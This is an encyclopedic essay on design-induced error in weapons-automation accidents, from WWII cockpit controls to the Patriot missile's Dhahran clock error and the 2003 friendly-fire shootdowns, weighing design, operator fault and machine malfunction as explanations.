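# Design-induced error as an explanation of weapons automation accidents

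## What design-induced error means

Design-induced error is a mistake that the design of equipment, tasks or training makes likely for any competent person in the same position. It is one explanation an inquiry can consider when an automated weapon destroys an airliner or a friendly aircraft, even though the crew was trained and had equipment meant to tell friend from enemy. Two others are operator fault, where someone in the crew fell below the standard reasonably expected in that post, and machine malfunction, where a component or program failed to do what its designers specified.

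Human-factors researchers, who study how people perform with equipment, have proposed design-induced error as an explanation for several well-known military accidents, including the shootdowns of allied aircraft by American Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988. The idea comes from aircraft cockpits of the 1940s, which had little automation, and the cockpit cases still show most clearly what evidence for such an explanation looks like.

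### Wheels, flaps and altimeters

During the Second World War, pilots of several American aircraft types kept retracting their wheels after landing. They meant to retract the flaps, the wing panels that give extra lift at low speed, but moved the wrong control. In *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, Roscoe (1997) recalled that the problem was brought in 1943 to Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio. Chapanis found that the wheel and flap controls in the P-47, B-17 and B-25 were side by side and identical or nearly identical. In the C-47 they were apart and required quite different movements, and C-47 copilots never made the mistake. As a wartime fix, the Army put a small rubber-tired wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap control, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. Pilots of the modified aircraft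 stopped retracting their wheels after landing, and this shape coding became standard worldwide after the war.

Neither rival answer can account for that sequence. The landing gear worked as specified. If careless pilots had been the cause, a new knob should have made no difference, and the C-47 should have had such accidents too. However, Roscoe was writing from memory and old correspondence more than fifty years later, and he gave no accident counts, so his "never" and "stopped" may be too absolute.

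Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at the same base, looked for more such cases after the war. They collected 460 errors in the use of aircraft controls from interviews and written reports, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). A newspaper article from the period, *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, gave the breakdown of errors in an Air Force study that was very probably theirs. Half the errors involved operating the wrong control, and one in eight of all errors involved confusing the flaps with the wheels.

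For a companion report, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), Fitts and Jones collected 270 errors in reading instruments. The most common specific error, described by 36 pilots, was misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet. The dial had three pointers. The largest went round once every 1,000 feet, so it was in the same position at 1,500 feet as at 2,500, and only the smaller pointers showed the difference. Before a flight, one B-17 pilot meant to set his altimeter to the field elevation of 800 feet but set it to minus 200, where the large pointer is in the same position. Pilots who misread the altimeter in the air usually believed they were higher than they were, which is the more dangerous mistake on a night approach.

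First pilots had made 125 of the 270 errors and cadets 48, and Fitts and Jones concluded that no single class or experience level of pilot accounted for them. These counts are good evidence that beginners are not the only pilots who misread dials, but they are weaker evidence about error rates. Fitts and Jones collected the errors by asking pilots to report them, and 187 of the 524 forms returned described an instrument error. They did not know how many hours each group had flown, and they started from the stated assumption that many "pilot errors" were really due to the design of instruments.

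Accident counts that could be compared with fleet size came later, from civil aviation. By then officials were using the phrase, as in the title of the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Design-Induced Pilot Error* (1967). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reviewed every inadvertent landing-gear retraction between 1975 and 1978 and reported the results in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-80-56 through -58* (1980). The Beech Bonanza made up about 30 percent of light single-engine aircraft with retractable gear but had 16 of that group's 24 such accidents. The Beech Baron made up 16 percent of light twins but had 21 of 39. If all these aircraft flew similar hours, the Bonanza had between four and five times the accident rate of its competitors, and the Baron about six times. Investigators found four faults in the two cockpits, whose basic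 panel design was 35 years old. The knobs were hard to tell apart by feel, the gear and flap controls were in nonstandard places, a bar obstructed the pilot's view and reach of them, and the gear control had no guard.

From the 1984 models on, the Baron's landing gear switch was in the standard position, but trouble continued in older Barons. The *Baron Safety Review*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), found that between 1982 and 1993 Baron pilots were nearly five times as likely as pilots of comparable aircraft to extend or retract the gear at the wrong time. It attributed this to training as well as design. The switch guard also remained optional, and the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2022) described a Baron without one.

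The new layout, though better, could induce the same error in a pilot used to the old one. Aviation Accident Summaries reproduces the NTSB's findings on a pilot who had flown older Barons for many years and whose company had bought a 1984 model two days before its landing gear retracted on the ground. The pilot thought he might have moved the lever but did not recall doing so, and the investigators listed "negative habit interference" as a factor. Whether a design is good or bad therefore depends on the people who will use it and what they have learned, so the definition of design-induced error has to include training.

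In *Lectures on Men and Machines*, a course for naval engineering officers, the psychologists Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947) said that people could do little to change the human being and would have to leave that to evolution, but that engineers could change the machine.

### Active failures and latent conditions

A designer chooses the shape of a cockpit knob years before a pilot lands badly with it. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, built a general account of accidents on that delay. Active failures are errors and violations by the people at the controls that have an immediate bad effect. Latent failures, which he later called latent conditions, are weaknesses that designers, managers, regulators or trainers created earlier and that lie dormant until events expose them. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge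 in 1987 with its bow doors open, which was an active failure. The latent failures Reason found behind it were an overworked, undermanned crew and strong pressure from management to keep to the docking schedule at Dover.

A weapon's latent conditions can come from decisions about design, training and command. Engineers decide what a screen will show long before a crew has only seconds to read it. Instructors decide which situations operators will have practiced. Commanders decide how many people stand a watch and whether the crew will get into more trouble for firing late or for firing wrongly. Reason thought his human-factors colleagues had put too much effort into fixing the interface, the visible part of the problem, and too little into the management decisions behind it.

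Reason's figures came from nuclear power. An industry analysis of 180 event reports had identified 387 root causes, and Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of them. That number depends on how the causes are classified. Human performance problems made up 52 percent of the causes, and the 8 percent appears to be only those that the analysts had labeled failure to follow procedures. Lack of knowledge or training, which made up a slightly larger share, was attributed to the organization. That is reasonable, since operators do not design their own training, but an inquiry that has to decide whether a crew or its trainers were at fault cannot take that attribution for granted.

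A worse difficulty, which Reason recognized, is that every large organization has flaws, so anyone who works backward from a disaster will always find some. He compared latent failures to pathogens in a body, and conceded that the comparison would be worthless if investigators could find the pathogens only after the patient fell ill. This objection does not apply to the Baron's cockpit, because anyone could inspect it before the next accident, and other aircraft without its faults had fewer such accidents. An explanation of a single shootdown needs comparable evidence.

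### What automation adds

The pilot with his hand on the wrong lever was still doing the job himself, but automation can hand some or all of the job to a machine. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of automation as the use of devices in place of human organs of "observation, decision, or effort." Sheridan set out ten levels of automation. At the first, the computer offers no help. At the fourth, it suggests one course of action. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at the sixth, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At the tenth, it acts on its own and ignores the operator.

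Two phrases common in debates about weapons correspond to the middle of that scale. With a person in the loop (level five), the weapon fires only if the person authorizes it, so a mistaken shot happens only if someone approves it. With a person on the loop (level six), the weapon fires unless the person stops it, so a mistaken shot can happen just because nobody objects in time. Autonomy is the extent to which a machine selects and carries out actions without a person's decision, and it increases toward the top of the scale. It depends on how the machine is used as much as on the machine itself. For example, a Patriot operator can move a battery up the scale by switching it from semi-automatic to automatic operation when a ballistic missile approaches.

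Either way, the operator's work becomes supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated process and intervening when needed. The operator depends on the human-machine interface, which consists of the displays, controls, alerts and procedures through which people and a system exchange information and commands. Hawley and colleagues depict air defense as a closed circuit, in which information passes across the interface to the operator and his commands pass back. An operator at a missile console normally sees a symbol instead of the aircraft itself, and a computer may already have selected the type of symbol. A pilot could have looked down at the lever, but the missile operator may only be able to check the symbol against another part of the same system.

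### The weak claim and the strong one

Calling a shootdown design-induced means that the combination of interface, training and organization led competent people into error. They still erred, by approving an attack they should have refused or by letting one run that they should have stopped. The machine may also have misclassified its target, which can happen even when it works exactly as specified. On this account, neither fact explains the accident, because both would probably have recurred with another competent crew and equipment in perfect order. The best proof would be that the mistake persists when the crew changes but disappears when the design changes. Chapanis had both kinds of evidence, if Roscoe remembered correctly.

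The strength of the claim depends on what "likely" means. In the weak form, the error is more likely than it would be under a better design, so the design contributed. In the strong form, the error is more likely than not, meaning that most competent crews in the same position would have made the same mistake.

The weak form is fairly easy to establish but does little to settle who or what was to blame. A poor display may have raised the risk while the crew was also negligent or a component was also broken, and an inquiry can spread the blame over all of them. The strong form would largely clear the crew, since a crew that did what most competent crews would have done can hardly have fallen below the standard expected of a competent crew, but it is much harder to establish. Even the Baron accidents are not enough to establish it, because pilots retracted the gear by mistake 21 times in four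 years but did not do so in an enormous number of other landings. The strong form might hold for a narrower situation, such as that of a pilot who is distracted or under stress and whose habits come from aircraft with the two controls reversed. The NTSB reported that investigators had often named those circumstances, but nobody counted how many pilots in them moved the right lever. An advocate can keep narrowing the situation until it includes only the crew that erred, but the strong form is then true of every accident and means nothing. To apply it fairly, an inquiry has to define the situation by what the crew could see, what it had learned and how much time it had, and then ask what other crews would have done.

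Even the strong form does not excuse every error. Reason's later chapter *Engineering a Safety Culture* rejects a no-blame culture as "neither feasible nor desirable" and keeps sanctions for acts such as sabotage, drug abuse and reckless disregard of rules. It also quotes British Airways' policy, which considered discipline over a reported incident only where no "reasonably prudent employee" with the same training and experience would have acted as this one did. That test is much easier to meet than the strong form. If three competent crews in ten would have fired, the crew that fired passes the airline's test, but the strong form is false because the other seven would have held back.

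## The two explanations it rejects: operator fault and machine malfunction

Officials often discuss a mistaken shootdown as a choice between human and mechanical error. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency was asked at a Senate hearing in April 2003 which of the two explained why Patriot batteries had just shot down two allied jets. There are serious arguments for both answers, and anyone who proposes design-induced error has to show what those answers leave unexplained.

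### The case against the crew

Armed forces hold commanders answerable for whatever their units do. The U.S. Army's command policy regulation, *AR 600–20* (2025), makes commanders responsible for everything their command "does or fails to do." Commanders can delegate authority and hold subordinates responsible for how they use it, but they keep overall responsibility. *The Commanding Officer* (2002), the Navy's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes a commanding officer's responsibility "absolute" unless competent authority or the regulations limit it.

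A commander's responsibility begins long before a battle. Army commanders must train their soldiers and keep equipment ready. Navy captains must have equipment inspected and tested, and must know of conditions that could make the ship less effective. Someone who holds commanders to these duties can accept that a display was confusing and still blame the captain, who had months to discover the problem and drill the crew on it.

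However, military law distinguishes answering for an accident from causing it. A legal text from the court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company carried out the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, affirms the custom that a commander is responsible for everything the unit does. But the text, which Digital History reproduces, limits criminal responsibility to commanders who knowingly took part in their men's crimes or knowingly failed to stop them when they could. For war crimes, it adds commanders who should have known and did not take "necessary and reasonable steps." The custom alone cannot establish operator fault, because it holds a commander responsible even when the crew was careful.

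To find fault, an inquiry needs a standard of conduct. The usual legal standard is what a reasonable person of ordinary care and skill would have done in the same circumstances. For a specialized post, it is what a competent holder of that post would have done. Neither an officer's sincere effort nor a fatal outcome determines whether the officer met this standard. The circumstances include the equipment and the training, so a fair inquiry has to examine the design before it can find fault.

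Advocates of operator fault can reply that catching the machine's mistakes is the crew's job. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that computers have little capacity to handle ambiguous situations, and that this task falls to the operators, if they have the time and expertise. The military trains and pays them to do it and gives them the means to stop an engagement. Even in the Patriot's automatic mode, when the crew is only on the loop, an operator can abort the missile in flight. On this view, a false label on a screen is a poor excuse, because crews are there partly to catch false labels.

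After a Patriot destroyed a Navy F-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who gave orders to the batteries from battalion level, because it thought there had been enough evidence after launch to terminate the engagement. Hawley, an Army psychologist who later studied the Patriot shootdowns, called this hindsight bias and said the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The board may have been right that the evidence was available, but that does not establish that a competent officer would have noticed and understood it before the missile hit, which the reasonable-person test requires.

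Operator fault also has a practical strength as an explanation because it identifies someone who could have acted otherwise. If the operator had aborted the missile in time, the aircraft would probably have survived, and investigators can establish that without reconstructing a contractor's decisions from twenty years earlier. Commanders can also retrain or replace an operator within weeks, while a new display may take years. But designers and trainers could have acted otherwise too. The operator is the easiest person to identify because he had the last chance to prevent the accident, but he may not be the one who fell short. If he isn't, replacing him leaves the next operator with the same console and the same training.

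### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

A finding of machine malfunction can clear a crew of all blame. On February 25, 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the air base there, never fired at it. The Army later blamed "an inexact computer software calculation," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, confirmed this. GAO investigators examined the tracking and engagement programs and redid the key calculations to check the Army's correction.

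The Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be next and draws a window, called the range gate, around that place. The radar then processes only what is inside the window. If it finds the object there, the system confirms that it is a Scud and tracks it. If the window is in the wrong place, the system loses the target.

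The Patriot's computer predicted the Scud's next position from its velocity and the time of the last detection. The system's clock recorded the time since startup as a whole number of tenths of a second. The program had to multiply this count by one-tenth to get seconds, but a binary computer cannot store one-tenth exactly, just as a decimal calculator cannot store one-third exactly.

In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, Skeel calculated the size of the error. The computer's registers, which held numbers during a calculation, were 24 bits long and kept 23 binary digits after the point, so the smallest step they could represent was 1/2²³, or 1/8,388,608. One-tenth equals 838,860.8 of those steps, but the computer dropped the final 0.8. Its value for one-tenth was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so it lost roughly 0.00000009537 seconds at each tenth-of-a-second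 tick. Over the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours, the loss adds up to 0.3433 seconds.

GAO calculated how far the window moved as the system kept running:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A shift of 55 meters was 20 percent of the window. The system could no longer track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, after about 20 hours of running. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO puts the shift by then at 687 meters, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 meters per second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 576 meters. Either shift would have put the Scud far outside the window.

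Skeel noticed a puzzle in this arithmetic. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both pulse times contain almost the same error, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of it. Over an interval of one second, the remaining error would misplace a Scud by less than two millimeters. Skeel found that programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine when they adapted the Patriot to ballistic missiles, but had not inserted it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the rounding error, which had nearly canceled out before the change, remained at its full 0.3433 seconds.

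No operator could have seen this happening. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper based on published sources, the crew expected the missile because a unit farther forward had tracked it, but saw no sign of it on the display. Another crew with the same software and running time would have failed too. Malfunction can be a very strong explanation in such a case because engineers can repeat the calculation, correct it and check the correction without judging anyone's state of mind.

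### Short runs and a late patch

Even at Dhahran, the software was only part of the explanation. Engineers originally designed the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. A battery was supposed to operate in one place for only a few hours, so that the enemy would not find it. In the Gulf, the batteries generally stayed in permanent positions and faced missiles two and a half times as fast. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so doing this every few hours would have kept the window close to its target.

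The Army had known about the drift for two weeks. On February 11, the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received data from recorders that the Israelis had attached to their Patriots. The data showed the 20 percent shift after eight hours. American commanders had decided not to use recorders because they feared the devices would cause an unexpected shutdown, and under the doctrine of command responsibility they would have to answer for that choice.

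Project officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual, but wrote a correction and released it on February 16. They did not use the data to work out when the system would become useless, although this required only simple proportion. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long was too long, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. Saǧlam added that the software had reached Riyadh, the Saudi capital, on February 24 but did not have the highest delivery priority.

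Dhahran may not have been a malfunction in the strict sense. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, notes that GAO did not say whether the requirements set a maximum running time. If they set none, the program failed to meet its specification. If they limited the system to runs of a few hours, the program may have met its specification while the Army used it outside that limit. In either case, Ladkin found two design mistakes. The program represented time in an unsuitable form, and it measured time from start-up, which has no physical connection to a missile's path. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the miscalculation.

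### When every part works

Investigators found a faulty calculation in the Dhahran case, but many accidents have no such fault. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argued that accidents can also come from components that work but interact unsafely. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long distinguished reliability from safety on these grounds. A reliable component does what its specification requires, but the specification may be dangerous, or may become dangerous when engineers connect the component to others.

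In a hypothetical air defense system, a radar reports the speed and direction of every object, a program labels anything fast and diving as a missile, and a launcher fires at whatever has that label. If a friendly jet dives toward its base, the launcher will fire at it even though all three parts work as designed. Technicians who test the parts afterward will find nothing broken, because the danger came from the labeling rule and from the decision to let it control a launcher. The three-pointer altimeter was a simpler case, since pilots misread it even when it worked. Dulac and colleagues noted that employees may also compromise safety while doing their jobs well in pursuit of other goals.

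Investigators who count only broken components as machine failures tend to blame the crew for everything else. Ding's *Machine Failing* traces this to the usual definition of software failure as code that does not meet its requirements. If the code met them, investigators report that the software performed flawlessly and blame the crew. In Ding's account, the Navy did this after the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, although later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's inquiry into the Vincennes also found that the ship's combat system had worked as designed. Such a finding can rule out a malfunction, but it does not show that the design was safe or that the crew was careless.

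### Two failures or one cause

Many people who know these cases blame both the operators and the equipment. Paul Scharre, in his preface to Hawley's report, attributed the 2003 Patriot shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures." This mixed view is often correct, and it avoids the false choice presented at the Senate hearing, but it leaves open whether the two failures merely happened together or had a common cause. Ding accepts that human error played a part in the accidents he studied, but makes the stronger claim that the way the military developed the systems "set end-users up to fail."

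An accident of this kind requires the machine to misidentify a target and the crew to miss the mistake, so its probability is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that the crew misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 and the crew misses one mislabeling in 20. The battery will shoot down one friendly aircraft in 20,000. Now suppose that the crew can check a label only against a display that uses the same bad data, and so misses nine mislabelings in ten. The battery will shoot down about one in 1,100, even though the machine errs no more often and the crew is just as careful.

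An inquiry that took the mixed view would list one machine failure and one human failure in each situation. It might recommend better software and more attentive operators, but in the second situation paying more attention would help little until the crew had an independent source of information. To support the design explanation, an inquiry has to identify the decision that made both failures likely.

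Dhahran fits that explanation only in part. The assumption that batteries would run for a few hours helps explain why the clock error survived so long and why officials gave crews no limit on running time. It does not explain why programmers left the new routine out of some places that needed it. That was a separate mistake, and the mixed view describes that part of the accident better.

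## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Army's human-factors studies

In 1991, the Patriot crew at Dhahran never saw the missile that killed 28 Americans. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews mistook allied aircraft for missiles. They shot down a British Tornado on March 22, killing both airmen, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing its pilot. Attacks on one's own or allied forces are called fratricide. The Army later asked its own psychologists to explain the shootdowns, and they mainly blamed the way the Army had automated the Patriot and trained its crews.

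### Rules from the edge of space

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode the crew is in the loop, though the computer tracks and classifies objects and helps prepare the shot. In automatic mode the crew is only on the loop. Semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than the Hawk, an earlier Army missile, but automatic mode was a much bigger change. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the rules for automatic mode were adapted from Safeguard's.

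Safeguard, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s, was the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles. Once someone gave permission to begin, its computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thought this was reasonable for a weapon meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and wasting an interceptor would have mattered far less than letting a warhead through.

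Patriot works at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the 2003 war and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. That is roughly 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the computer mislabeled one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, an invented rate, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. With no friendly aircraft overhead, the same computer would make no errors of this kind.

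Hawley called Patriot's automatic rules brittle because they handled ambiguity badly. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence what the computer was doing without taking over the engagement.

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Patriot had the mode because Safeguard's rules were available and because some situations in a war with the Soviet Union might have required it. Later upgrades let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to carry out each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army was very pleased with the automatic mode after the war.

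### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23 (still March 22 in Britain), the Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight at them. They queried it electronically and got no reply. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defense, and they did.

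A Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry investigated the loss alongside the Americans. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) presents the Board's findings and lists eight contributory factors. One was that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide. The system's computer recognized hostile missiles partly by their flight profile, and a Tornado descending toward its base met the criteria. The Board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

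The crew queried the aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a radio signal prompts an aircraft's transponder to reply with a code. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Tornado had a faulty transponder. Ground crew had tested it in Mode 4 before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no problem. However, the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It thought the most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. It is less clear whether the missing Mode 1 codes mattered, because a power failure may have disabled that mode too.

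The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Board considered that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working transponder. The poor communications may also have been why the Mode 1 codes never arrived.

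The best evidence for operator fault is the Board's belief that the Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited to fire. Its flight path was changing, and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Although this crew was fully trained, its training had covered generic threats, and it had little practice in spotting false alarms.

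The Board also wrote that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to soldiers). The two figures may be counted from different moments, but neither source explains its figure. Ten seconds would hardly have let the crew do more than accept or reject the symbol, whereas in a minute they might have called the neighboring battery. The British figure deserves more weight because the Board had witness statements from both countries and the Tornado's data recorder. Hawley mentioned his figure in passing, as an example of a ballistic missile engagement, which this was not.

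US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a simpler explanation. Its officials said that the transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and its investigators found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On the same day a British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame." The American account is close to an explanation by machine malfunction and the British one to design-induced error, though both clear the crew of breaking the rules. Of the Board's eight factors, the crew could perhaps have done something about the missing codes, but it had no say over the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, its own training, the Tornado's transponder or the route the Tornado flew.

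### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. The all-or-none automatic mode had no convenient point for one, so they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still track and classify targets, but the battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

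On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, on his way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing Central Command's summary, reports that a Patriot battery told the battalion's command center that an Iraqi missile was incoming, and the command center also designated the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the operators at the other posts more confident that the track was a missile.

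The tactical director at the command center then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted the batteries to prepare. What the order did depended on a setting at the batteries:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | No missile can leave | A missile leaves only if an operator authorizes it |
| **Automatic mode** | No missile can leave | A missile leaves unless an operator stops it |

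The order moves a battery from the left column to the right. In semi-automatic mode this is harmless because someone still has to authorize the shot, but in automatic mode it fires the weapon if a missile track is already on the screen. The batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

Hawley wrote that the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it in the rush. This is mode confusion, in which an operator believes a system is in a different mode from its actual one. The commanders' precaution of keeping the launchers on standby made the mistake easier, because a battery in automatic mode then held its fire just as one in semi-automatic mode would, and nobody got a reminder of the difference. The precaution also made the command to get ready the last step before launch. A director who wanted to prepare without firing could do so safely only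 by first having the batteries change modes.

The official summary partly supports Hawley's account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes it as saying that the command center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status," which is very close to the order Hawley reports. The Post paraphrased this as an order to launch, which would have made the shot deliberate. But the summary's next sentence says that the soldiers violated proper procedures for obtaining launch status, without specifying which. If those procedures required the director to check the batteries' mode, the case for operator fault is stronger than Hawley allows. White's father said that the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after his son reported seeing them launch, which left the director hardly any time to order the abort that an Army board later faulted him for not ordering.

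Accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. According to Central Command's summary, the batteries detected White's aircraft and mistook it for a missile, and Hawley wrote much the same in 2007. In his 2017 essay, however, he wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false track, and that nothing was flying where the screen showed a missile. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own seeker on the final approach. When it arrived, there was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker locked onto the F/A-18. If that is right, the crews were never evaluating White's aircraft as a possible target, and even a careful comparison of jets and missiles would not have helped them.

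After the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, and no Patriot fired again during the war.

### What the Army's psychologists found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air defense school, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right time after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The question reached the Army Research Laboratory by email, and the laboratory's director forwarded it to Hawley with the comment "???" Hawley had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and had warned against relying on automatic mode, so the shootdowns did not surprise him.

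Vane had complained of the operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation." Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading the papers of the official boards of inquiry, interviewing people around Fort Bliss, and watching crews train and operate. In October they told Vane that the trouble had begun years earlier, with designers, trainers, and commanders.

The designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. Little work went into identifying the remaining tasks, whether people could reasonably do them, or how to train them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Software upgrades did not fully solve this, and the warning did not appear in the manuals or training courses. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

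After 1991, Hawley wrote, air defense units came to prize fast reactions and unquestioning trust in the system, and to believe that it would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The laboratory expected such crews to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it, for psychological reasons that are not specific to soldiers.

Training did little to correct this. The Army's board of inquiry had called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard." It had also criticized the training as "rote drills," and Hawley agreed. Crews practiced air battles much as they practiced packing up and moving a battery, by repeating a routine until they were quick at it. The evaluations tested the same routines, so crews could pass every one and still have no experience with a track that looked like a missile but was not one.

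The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions in both the battery crew's control station and the battalion's command center. Hawley adds that after the 1991 war, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less, just as it was coming to rely on the mode that most needed skilled supervision.

The operators were formally in charge of a machine they were poorly placed to question. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) distinguished real human control from nominal control. They defined control as positive when the decision to shoot comes from conscious problem solving rather than from going along with the computer's recommendation, so having a person at the console is not enough. Their two recommendations to Vane were to redefine the role so that the operators' oversight was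 meaningful, and to reconsider how much expertise the job demanded.

The laboratory's argument is persuasive about the Army but less so about the two crews. By Hawley's account, Vane wanted to know how the air defense branch had got into a position where the incidents were "almost inevitable," rather than have the incidents themselves dissected again. The team therefore started from a conclusion that a skeptic would want it to prove, and it deliberately did not reconstruct what each operator saw and did. Its main written sources were classified, so outsiders must rely on its quotations from them.

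The agreement between the British and American findings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both sources are probably repeating a single finding. The British summary says that crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system." Hawley's 2007 report has almost the same words in quotation marks, and he explains that his unattributed quotations come from the classified board reports. The two countries' investigators had shared their information.

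Hawley has one piece of evidence that does not depend on the 2003 crews. The laboratory's staff later observed a different unit as it trained for and carried out a field test of new Patriot software, which was supposed to correct many of the faults seen in the war. Hawley reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent." The staff had noticed beforehand that the unit was poorly trained, so the test cannot separate the effects of bad training from those of a bad interface, but design-induced error covers both. The evidence lacks a count of the errors and a comparison with a well-trained crew on the same equipment.

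Researchers outside the Army have reached a similar conclusion. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) cataloged 28 air defense systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, including Patriot. They found that the operators of such systems are "unintentionally, set up to fail." Their work extends the argument to other systems, but it relies on case studies and documents rather than tests of crews, so it doesn't supply the missing comparison.

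### The Defense Science Board and the numbers

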